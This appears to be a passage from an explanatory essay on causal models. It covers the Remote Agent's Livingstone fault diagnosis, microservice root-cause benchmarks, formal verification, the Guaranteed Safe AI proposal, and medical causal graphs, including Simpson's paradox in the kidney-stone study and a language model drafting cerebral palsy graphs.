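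Livingstone's model had 57 components of 12 types, including 12 power switches with a sensor for each, and eight thrusters with a valve for each. Each switch had seven possible states, such as on, off, stuck on and stuck off, so the switches alone had 7¹², or about 14 billion, possible combinations. Instead of listing them all, Livingstone searched for the most likely combination consistent with the executive's commands and the sensor readings. For example, if the executive turned a switch off and current kept flowing, then either the switch had stuck or the current sensor was wrong, and readings from other sensors could show which.

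Livingstone's engineers kept its model small by leaving out numbers. It recorded a reading as high, low or normal, and which way each thruster turned the craft, but not by how much. The model also used a single state for a stuck switch, whether excess current had welded it shut or its driver had failed, because the repair was the same. Most component types had an "unknown" state that allowed any behaviour. Livingstone could therefore conclude that a part had failed in a way nobody had foreseen, which avoided part of the qualification problem.

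The engineers could not wait for real faults, so they fed the Remote Agent false sensor readings:

| Simulated fault | Response |
|---|---|
| the camera's power switch stuck on | try repeatedly to turn it off, then make a new plan with the camera left on |
| a device stopped communicating | reset its connection to the data system |
| a thruster valve stuck closed | narrow the fault to two valves and steer in a way that works whichever one is stuck |

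The Remote Agent met all the objectives of the test, but two real problems occurred, both outside the hardware that Livingstone's model described. On the second day, two threads in the executive (parts of a program that run at the same time) were each waiting for the other, so the Remote Agent failed to switch off the ion engine. This had never happened in thousands of runs on the ground. Engineers stopped the experiment and designed a shorter test overnight. During that test, a message with an important reading was lost between the spacecraft's ordinary software and the Remote Agent, which made the Remote Agent's estimate of the engine's state wrong. The error did no harm, and nobody found its cause.

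Livingstone, the diagnosis engine, was the most stable part of the project. Of the 580 problem reports the team filed during development, 85 concerned Livingstone and 233 the planner. Bernard and colleagues attribute this stability to mature technology and a task that hardly changed. The team could also test small pieces of the model separately because the components interacted little.

### Tracing faults in cloud software

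Many large websites are also designed as dozens of small programs, called *microservices*, which handle tasks such as payments or seat reservations and call one another. When one slows down, the services that depend on it slow down too, and engineers have to find where the trouble began. Researchers have built many programs for this task, called root-cause analysis, and several use causal graphs.

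The fault-diagnosis method CIRCA treats a fault as an intervention. It looks for a measurement that has changed in a way its direct causes don't explain. A barometer's needle would change this way if somebody pushed it while the air pressure stayed the same.

Hu, Liu and Fu (2026), in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, tested 16 methods on three public collections of faults that researchers had deliberately introduced. The scores below are the share of cases in which a method ranked the true source first, averaged over the applications or traffic scenarios in each collection. CIRCA scored highest among the causal methods on all three.

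| Collection | CIRCA | Best method without a causal graph |
|---|---|---|
| RCAEval, first release | 0.57 | 0.72 (BARO, which ranks measurements by how far they moved) |
| RCAEval, second release | 0.66 | 0.82 (a simple threshold rule) |
| PetShop | 0.45 | 0.64 (ranking by correlation) |

No simple method was best on every collection. The threshold rule that scored 0.82 on one collection scored only 0.07 on PetShop. On RCAEval's sock shop application, BARO's score fell from 0.85 in the first release to 0.07 in the second. The second release also recorded disk activity, and BARO identified the database's disk as the cause in 81 of 90 cases, whatever the real fault was. Adding a measurement to a monitoring system changes its set of variables, which can make a method that worked before fail.

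The causal methods were fragile too. Hu and colleagues found that CIRCA beat RCD, another causal method, on two applications with one version of the data tables and lost to it with the other. A third, CausalRCA, relied on a function that a newer version of a software library had removed. Without giving an error message, it returned the measurements in the order of the input file.

One reason the simple methods do well is that the tests are easy. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined 737 cases from older collections. In 68% of them, only the faulty service showed strong symptoms, so counting alarms was enough to find it. In another 18%, no service showed strong symptoms. A causal graph should help most when a different service looks worse than the faulty one, which happened in only 14% of cases.

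Fang and colleagues then built a harder collection by introducing 9,152 faults into a train-booking system with 50 services and keeping the 1,430 that users would have noticed. Eleven published methods, some of them causal, ranked the faulty service first in 21% of cases on average, and the best did so in 37%. CausalRCA took more than ten minutes to analyse eight minutes of data. *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (2026) evaluates nine causal-discovery methods and 21 fault-tracing methods, and warns that results on synthetic data may not carry over to real systems. In Fang and colleagues' summary of that evaluation, many methods struggled to beat random guessing on large systems.

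These results are much worse than Livingstone's, largely because cloud services meet fewer of the conditions. The design shows which service calls which, but not how a service's speed depends on memory, traffic and the speed of twenty others. Researchers therefore estimate the mechanisms from data, and sometimes the graph as well, which brings back the problems of causal discovery. Customer traffic also varies, some services send no monitoring data, and programmers keep releasing new versions. Most cases in the older tests don't require a good causal model, so those tests can't show whether one would help. Nobody has yet shown that a good causal model helps on the harder cases.

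### Proofs about programs

The code of a single program meets the conditions much better than the performance of a running website does. Each instruction sets a variable from other variables, and the programming language's definition specifies exactly how. Outside influences arrive only through the program's inputs and the computer it runs on, and the mechanisms stay the same until someone edits the code.

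Knowing how a program works makes it possible to prove things about it instead of only testing it. *AI and World Models* (Worden, 2026) gives the example of a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a huge table of unknown origin. If it passes 120 tests, we know only that those 120 answers are right. The usual method of multiplication is simple enough to prove correct for every pair of whole numbers, so tests only have to confirm that a program follows it.

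Most software used to be too laborious to prove correct. Proving the correctness of seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Language models can now write such proofs, though someone first has to fix any bug that breaks the property being proved.

Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that language models don't have to be reliable, because the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2025) describes a test in which ordinary language models produced code with a valid proof for 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, but for only 27% in Lean, which mathematicians use. Success on an older Dafny test had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

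A checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem covers what people care about. Suppose someone proves that a program will never crash with a memory error, whatever its input, as long as it runs in a single thread. The program could still give wrong answers, and this kind of proof would not have caught the fault that stopped the Remote Agent, in which two threads waited for each other. Bernard and colleagues considered that failure a strong reason for research on proving flight software correct.

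### Cars and their surroundings

A car's safety depends on fog, ice and other drivers as well as its software, so a proof about the software alone is not enough to show that the car is safe. *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) proposes an explicit causal model of the environment and the system's own condition. The model would combine strict rules with probabilities and define the circumstances in which the system can operate safely. The paper illustrates the method with automated driving.

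Engineers can use such a model, with simple physics, to turn a hazard into a requirement. A car that takes one second to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs v + v²/16 metres to stop from a speed of v metres per second. If its sensors have a range of 60 metres, it can safely drive at up to 24 metres per second (86 km/h). If fog cuts the range to 32 metres, the limit falls to 16 metres per second (58 km/h). Engineers can trace the limit back through the graph from stopping distance to sensor range to fog, and can replace one mechanism when the car gets a better sensor.

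A trained model that only predicts might miss how visibility affects safety. Zou (2026), in *What Today's “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, distinguishes learning that poor visibility goes with more collisions from knowing how safety changes when visibility gets worse. If human drivers slow down in fog just enough to cancel the danger, records of their driving could show no correlation at all, and a car trained on those records might treat fog as harmless.

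Driving as a whole is not a closed domain. The stopping-distance formula is reliable, but nobody can list everything that may appear on a road. Engineers therefore restrict where and when the car may drive, for example to certain roads in good weather, and call the permitted conditions its *operational design domain*. Rails also restrict where a train can go, and Worden points out that the safety case for a steam locomotive can therefore ignore streets, fields and beaches. Software restrictions are weaker than rails because the car has to notice when it has left the permitted conditions and then do something safe.

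### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Joseph Halpern, propose extending this kind of assurance to AI systems in general. They argue that testing alone can't rule out rare or hidden failures, and they compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better engineering theory later cut the rate to below 0.4% a decade.

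Their proposal has three parts. A *world model* describes how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of harm, that people can check. They rank possible world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | none, only assumptions hidden in the training data |
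| 1 | a trained simulator that nobody can read |
| 2 | a trained system that generates causal models, which people test against their own |
| 3 | causal models that human experts have fully checked |
| 4 | models proved to be valid summaries of the laws of physics |
| 5 | none, because the system is proved safe in every possible world |

A safety guarantee depends on the accuracy of its world model, and small errors add up over many steps. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a system proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in 1,000, the guaranteed probability of safety over 1,000 steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Raising it to 99% over the same number of steps requires an error rate of about one in 100,000.

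One objection is that the world is too complicated to model this accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. They add that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that they at least state theirs. Both points are fair, but neither shows that the weakened guarantee would be strong enough to be useful. Their third reply is that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would prove that accurate world models are possible. But such a system's model might exist only in its weights (level 1), where nobody can check it.

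People are even harder to model than physics. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that an accurate and readable model of human behaviour is probably out of reach, and suggest that the model should instead allow a set of possible behaviours for each person. The verifier must then show that the system is safe whichever one occurs, which can make the system very cautious. Suppose the model allows a pedestrian to step out from behind a parked van 5 metres ahead. By the same stopping formula, the car can then pass every parked van at no more than 4 metres per second (14 km/h). If the model rules out that behaviour, the car can go faster, but the proof no longer covers a child who runs into the road.

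Worden argues that the model must cover human society as well as the physical world, because an AI system's actions affect society at least as much. He wants models of what people know, believe and share, written as ordinary readable software, since he thinks nobody can build a usable theory of a large neural network. Such programs would face the same difficulties as Cyc, on a subject with no fixed vocabulary and few known mechanisms.

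The UK has put public money into the idea. In 2024, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder where David Dalrymple ("davidad") worked, began a programme called Safeguarded AI. Since then, the verifier has become easier to build, because language models have become better at writing proofs that a program can check. The world model has not benefited in the same way, because a proof checker can't establish whether a claim about pedestrians is true.

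Dalrymple and colleagues would let one system combine strong models of its machinery with weaker models of its social surroundings. For a robot arm behind a fence, most of the danger comes from the machinery, which the proof covers. They acknowledge that a chatbot is harder, since whether its advice does harm can depend on many facts about the person who receives it. Its safety then depends on the weakly modelled part.

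## Medicine and biology: small graphs built for one question

Nobody designed the human body, so doctors have no equivalent of a circuit diagram. Medicine also meets few of the five conditions for a closed domain, because many mechanisms are only partly known and many outside influences affect patients. Medical researchers still use explicit causal graphs, but they build each one around a single treatment and a single outcome. They draw perhaps a dozen variables around the pair and use the graph to decide which ones to account for when comparing patients.

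### Two operations for kidney stones

In a study of patients treated in London, Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986), in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi*, counted a treatment as successful if the kidney stones were gone or smaller than 2 millimetres after three months. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of patients and a keyhole operation in 83%. The keyhole operation also cost about half as much. *Confounding*, an article on the computer scientist Léon Bottou's website, splits the results by the size of the stones:

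| | Open surgery | Keyhole operation |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery did better than keyhole surgery on both small and large stones, but worse overall. Statisticians call this kind of reversal *Simpson's paradox*. It happened here because doctors used open surgery mostly for large stones, which are harder to treat. Of the 350 open-surgery patients, 263 had large stones, compared with 80 of the 350 keyhole patients.

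A fairer comparison asks what would have happened if all 700 patients had had the same operation. Of these patients, 357 (51%) had small stones and 343 (49%) had large ones, so

P(success | do(open surgery)) = 0.51 × 0.931 + 0.49 × 0.730 ≈ 0.83

P(success | do(keyhole)) = 0.51 × 0.867 + 0.49 × 0.688 ≈ 0.78

This is called *adjusting* for stone size, and it puts open surgery ahead by 5.4 percentage points. The study had only 700 patients, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 12 points, so chance alone could explain the lead. The adjustment shows that the raw comparison was misleading, but it doesn't establish that open surgery is better.

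### The back-door rule

Stone size affects both the choice of operation and the chance of success, so it is a *confounder*, a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. In larger graphs it is harder to see which variables to adjust for. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, explains a rule for choosing them that he introduced in 1993.

Treatment and outcome can be associated through several paths in a graph. Paths whose arrows all run forward from the treatment to the outcome carry the treatment's effect. A path that starts with an arrow *into* the treatment is a *back-door path*. In the kidney stone graph there is one:

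operation ← stone size → success

It makes the operation and its success go together for reasons that have nothing to do with what the operation does. According to the *back-door rule*, adjusting for a variable gives the right answer if

1. the treatment doesn't affect that variable, directly or indirectly, and
2. the variable blocks every back-door path.

Adjusting for a common cause or an intermediate step blocks the path it lies on, but a path through a common effect is already blocked, and adjusting for that effect opens it. This is the same explaining away that links two diseases once a patient has a fever that either could cause.

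The rule requires only the graph. Researchers don't need to know why large stones are harder to remove or how each doctor chose an operation, because the success rates come from the data. This makes the method practical in a field whose mechanisms are only partly known. The rule is sufficient but not necessary (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to Simpson's Paradox*), so researchers can sometimes work out an effect in other ways when no variable satisfies it.

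### The same numbers with the opposite answer

Now suppose that the table describes two drugs instead. A coin flip decided which patient took which drug, the columns are drug A and drug B, and the rows for small and large stones are patients whose blood pressure was low or high a week *after* treatment. Drug B brought blood pressure down to the low range in 270 of 350 patients, and drug A in only 87. The graph is now

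drug → blood pressure → recovery

with a second arrow straight from drug to recovery. Nothing but the coin affects the choice of drug, so there is no back-door path to block, and blood pressure fails the first condition because the drug changes it. The raw figures are therefore correct, and drug B is better by 83% to 78%. Someone who adjusted for blood pressure would be comparing patients who ended up with the same blood pressure, which removes the main way that drug B helps, and would recommend the worse drug.

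The numbers are the same as before, so no statistical test could show which table to believe. Pearl credits the statisticians Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick with demonstrating this in 1981, using an example about plants.

A tempting shortcut is to adjust for everything that happened before the treatment. Pearl gives a graph in which this fails too, and the following story fits it. Wealthier patients are more likely to choose a certain drug and more likely to have seen a specialist. Patients with a family history of the disease are also more likely to have seen a specialist, and less likely to recover:

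drug ← wealth → specialist visit ← family history → recovery

The specialist visit came before the drug, but it is a common effect of wealth and family history, so the path through it is blocked unless we adjust for it. Among patients who have seen a specialist, those who aren't wealthy are more likely to have a family history. Adjusting for the visit therefore creates a false link between the drug and recovery.

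Adjusting for more variables doesn't necessarily bring the answer closer to the truth. In one of Pearl's hypothetical examples, students who smoke get higher grades than those who don't. Within each age group, smokers get lower grades, but among students of the same age and parental income, they get higher grades again.

### Graphs in published studies

Tennant, Murray and colleagues (2020), in *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders*, reviewed 234 health studies from 1999 to 2017 that reported using causal graphs. Only 144 made a graph available. The median graph had 12 variables and 29 arrows, and the largest had 28 variables.

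These graphs are small but dense. The median graph links nearly half of the 66 pairs formed by its 12 variables, whereas the MUNIN network links about one pair in 400. A large causal network has to be sparse, or it would need too many numbers and take too long to query. A graph used only to choose adjustments can be dense because nobody computes with all of its mechanisms at once. Tennant and colleagues recommend drawing an arrow between any two variables unless there is a reason to leave it out, since omitting an arrow means assuming there is no effect at all.

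Only eight of the 144 studies (6%) cited evidence for any arrow, and none reported checking the graph against the study's data, although a graph that leaves out arrows implies independences between variables that software can test. Tennant and colleagues wondered whether researchers left out plausible arrows because they were reluctant to declare a causal relationship without firm evidence.

Graphs in leading journals are only somewhat better. Deng and Du (2026), in *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals*, examined 72 graphs from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and *The BMJ*. The researchers who drew them cited published evidence for the arrows in 15% of the graphs, mentioned evidence without citing it in another 15%, and gave no basis in the remaining 70%. In 54% of cases, the adjustment in the analysis differed from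 the one the graph implied. Some studies lacked data on a confounder in their graph, and others adjusted for variables that were not confounders or not in the graph. Deng and Du did not examine whether these differences changed the results.

It is therefore unclear how much the graphs improve the estimates, and Tennant and colleagues call the question contested. The stronger argument for using graphs is that readers can see the assumptions and object to a particular arrow, which they cannot do when a study only lists the variables it adjusted for.

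### Confounders that nobody measured

*Confounding* suggests that the availability of an experienced surgeon may be another confounder in the kidney stone study, since it could influence both the choice of operation and its success. The table has no data on surgeons, so it can't show whether adjusting for this would reverse the answer again.

Randomising which operation each patient gets solves this because it removes every arrow into the treatment, including arrows from causes nobody has thought of. When a trial is impossible or unethical, researchers can instead do a *sensitivity analysis*, which estimates how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the conclusion.

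Suppose that an experienced surgeon raises the success rate by the same amount for either operation and any stone, and that experienced surgeons performed more of the open operations. The false advantage this gives to open surgery is the surgeon's effect multiplied by the gap between the two operations in how often an experienced surgeon performed them. To cancel the whole 5.4 points, the gap would have to be:

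| An experienced surgeon raises success by | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| 5 points | impossible, since it would exceed 100 points |
| 10 points | 54 points |
| 20 points | 27 points |
| 30 points | 18 points |

In the third row, for example, experienced surgeons might have performed 67% of the open operations and 40% of the keyhole ones, which is plausible. Stone size changed the success rate by about 19 points, and the share of patients with large stones differed by 52 points between the operations, so stone size shifted the comparison by about 10 points. A hidden confounder with a little over half that effect would eliminate open surgery's lead.

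The first row illustrates a condition that the statistician Jerome Cornfield worked out in the 1950s. A hidden variable can explain an association between a treatment and an outcome only if its own association with the outcome is at least as strong. *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* applies this condition to stone size. The success rate was 88% for small stones and 72% for large ones, a gap of 16 points, while the two operations differed by 5 points.

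Large effects are much harder to attribute to a hidden confounder. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, so a hidden trait that caused both smoking and cancer would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers to account for the difference. Cornfield and his colleagues made this argument in 1959 against the idea that smoking itself was harmless. Many modern treatments have effects closer in size to the gap between the two kidney operations, so a moderate hidden confounder could still matter.

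### Checking a stroke model against a trial

Sometimes researchers can compare a graph's answer with a randomised trial. *Estimating Individualized Treatment Effects in Acute Ischemic Stroke with Causal Transformation Models* (2026) fitted a model based on a causal graph to observational records of stroke patients from several hospitals. It then predicted the effect of thrombectomy, a procedure in which doctors pull a blood clot out of an artery in the brain, and compared the prediction with a trial called MR CLEAN:

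| | Good outcome without thrombectomy | Good outcome with thrombectomy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | 19.1% | 32.6% | 13.5 points (95% interval 5.1 to 21.9) |
| Model | 38.3% | 49.1% | 10.8 points |

The predicted benefit is close to the measured one, but this was a weak test, because any prediction between 5 and 22 points would have been consistent with the trial. The predicted rates are much too high for the trial's patients, so the model would have misled a doctor who wanted to know a patient's chances. The most likely reason is that the two groups of patients differed in age and stroke severity. The researchers also suggest this explanation for the smaller predicted benefit. This is the same transportability problem as in the Los Angeles and New York example.

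The meta-analysis *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* paired real trials with studies that use observational data to imitate a trial, whether or not those studies draw a causal graph. By one measure, the estimates agreed in 73 of 106 pairs (69%), and the correlation between them was 0.58. Careful adjustment gets the answer roughly right more often than not, but it fails often enough that a trial is still worth doing when possible.

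### Walking with cerebral palsy

Children with cerebral palsy, in which a brain injury around the time of birth impairs movement, use two to three times as much energy to walk as other children. Gill, Steele and colleagues (2023) investigated which impairments were responsible in *Causal modelling demonstrates metabolic power is largely affected by gait kinematics*. They could not answer this by experiment, since nobody can change a child's muscle stiffness while keeping the child's gait the same.

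The researchers drew a graph that included the children's walking pattern, muscle strength, muscle stiffness, two measures of motor control, possible confounders such as age and height, and the original brain injury, which was unmeasured. Using data on 2,157 children, they estimated that walking pattern affected energy use about twice as much as any other factor, and that strength had the smallest effect.

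Which variables to adjust for depends on the question. Gill and colleagues adjusted for walking speed when they estimated the effect of the walking pattern, but not when they estimated the effect of motor control. Poor motor control changes how fast a child walks, and that change is part of its effect on energy use.

Unlike the studies that Tennant and colleagues reviewed, this one tested its graph. Wherever the graph implied that two variables should be independent, the remaining correlation was below 0.2, and the researchers treated anything below 0.3 as acceptable. With 2,157 children the standard error is about 0.02, so this lenient threshold would pass a correlation of 0.15, which is seven standard errors from zero.

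### Giving a language model the medical literature

Batool, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used this graph as an answer key in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Causal Discovery in Cerebral Palsy*. Their version has 11 variables and 30 arrows. They took a second answer key, with 8 variables and 16 arrows, from Steele and Schwartz (2022), *Causal Effects of Motor Control on Gait Kinematics After Orthopedic Surgery*, a study of children who had several bone and muscle operations at once.

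The team collected more than 2,500 papers on walking and cerebral palsy and removed the two that had published the graphs. For each pair of variables, they asked a language model whether one directly causes the other and in which direction. The model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, worked either from descriptions of the variables alone or with extracts from the literature that a search program had picked out. The team tried four such programs. RAPTOR, for example, finds summaries of groups of passages, while LightRAG also uses a graph of the concepts in the papers. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is a perfect match:

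| Method | Energy graph | Surgery graph |
|---|---|---|
| PC algorithm, from patient data alone | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Language model with descriptions only | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Language model with LightRAG | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Language model with RAPTOR | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| An arrow between every pair, in the right direction | 0.71 | 0.73 |

The last row, which is not from the paper, follows from the sizes of the two graphs. It shows the score for putting the variables in the correct causal order and linking every pair. No method scored higher on the surgery graph. The language model scored 0.71 there by drawing arrows between 26 of the 28 pairs, 15 of them correctly. Its score is therefore little evidence of whether it can tell which pairs have a direct link.

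The result for the energy graph is more impressive. With RAPTOR, the model drew 40 arrows, which included 29 of the 30 true ones. The literature evidently supplied something the model lacked, although the collection may still have contained papers that discuss the published graph. One search method did worse with 30 passages than with 20, so more reading did not always help.

Both answer keys are experts' assumptions, so a high score means that the model agrees with the experts. The scores also count all mistakes equally, although some matter more to a researcher choosing adjustments. A missing arrow can hide a confounder, but an extra arrow in the right direction usually just adds an unnecessary adjustment. A more relevant test would check whether the model's graph leads to the right list of variables to adjust for.

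Small, dense graphs suit language models better than large, sparse ones such as MUNIN, where even a low error rate produces more mistakes than there are true arrows. In the energy graph, more than half of the 55 pairs of variables have an arrow, and an expert can check the model's answer on every pair in an afternoon.

### Why the graphs stay small

A causal graph for estimating the effect of one treatment on one outcome can leave out most medical knowledge. It can usually omit the steps between treatment and outcome, since the effect includes whatever happens along the way. It can also omit causes that affect only the outcome. It must include the common causes of treatment and outcome, even unmeasured ones, and the variables needed to block the paths through them.

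Each extra variable also makes the graph harder to defend, because every pair of variables requires a decision about whether an arrow connects them. A graph of 12 variables has 66 pairs, and one of 28 has 378. Larger graphs are also harder to read. Tennant and colleagues miscounted the arrows or variables in 39% of the graphs on their first attempt, and more often in the larger ones. Adjusting for many variables also splits the patients into smaller groups. Cell biologists can try to find every arrow, as in the Sachs network of 11 signalling molecules, because they can block one molecule at a time and observe the others, which doctors can rarely do with patients.

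Health researchers have published hundreds of these graphs, but joining them into a model of medicine is difficult, partly because each study estimates very little of its own graph. A study whose graph has 29 arrows typically estimates one number, the effect of the treatment on the outcome, and no mechanism for the other arrows. The calculation also gives numbers for the adjustment variables, but these don't supply the missing mechanisms. When Gill and colleagues held speed and motor control fixed to isolate the effect of the walking pattern, the figure for motor control left out its influence through speed and walking pattern. Researchers often misread such figures as full effects.

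Another obstacle is that graphs can group the same variables differently, as the two cerebral palsy graphs do. Katherine Steele and Michael Schwartz worked on both, the patients came from the same hospital, and both graphs use the same index of walking pattern. But the energy graph has separate variables for strength, stiffness and the two kinds of motor control, while the surgery graph combines all of these with twisted bones and tight joints in a single variable called baseline impairment. An arrow from baseline impairment to the change in walking doesn't show which impairment matters, so nobody can attach it to the right point in the energy graph. Each grouping made sense for its own graph's question. About one in six of the graphs that Tennant and colleagues reviewed had a bundled variable of this kind.

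Graphs from different teams would be harder still to match. *Reporting Standards for Bayesian Network Modelling* notes that experts from different fields may use the same word for some time before realising that they mean different things by it. It recommends that each project write a dictionary defining every variable and how to measure it. This settles the vocabulary within one project, but two projects can still define "severe" differently.

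A joined model would also have to record which mechanisms are the same across groups of patients and include the links between diseases that QMR-DT left out. Researchers would have to do this work for every pair of graphs they joined, but they can finish a study of one treatment without it.
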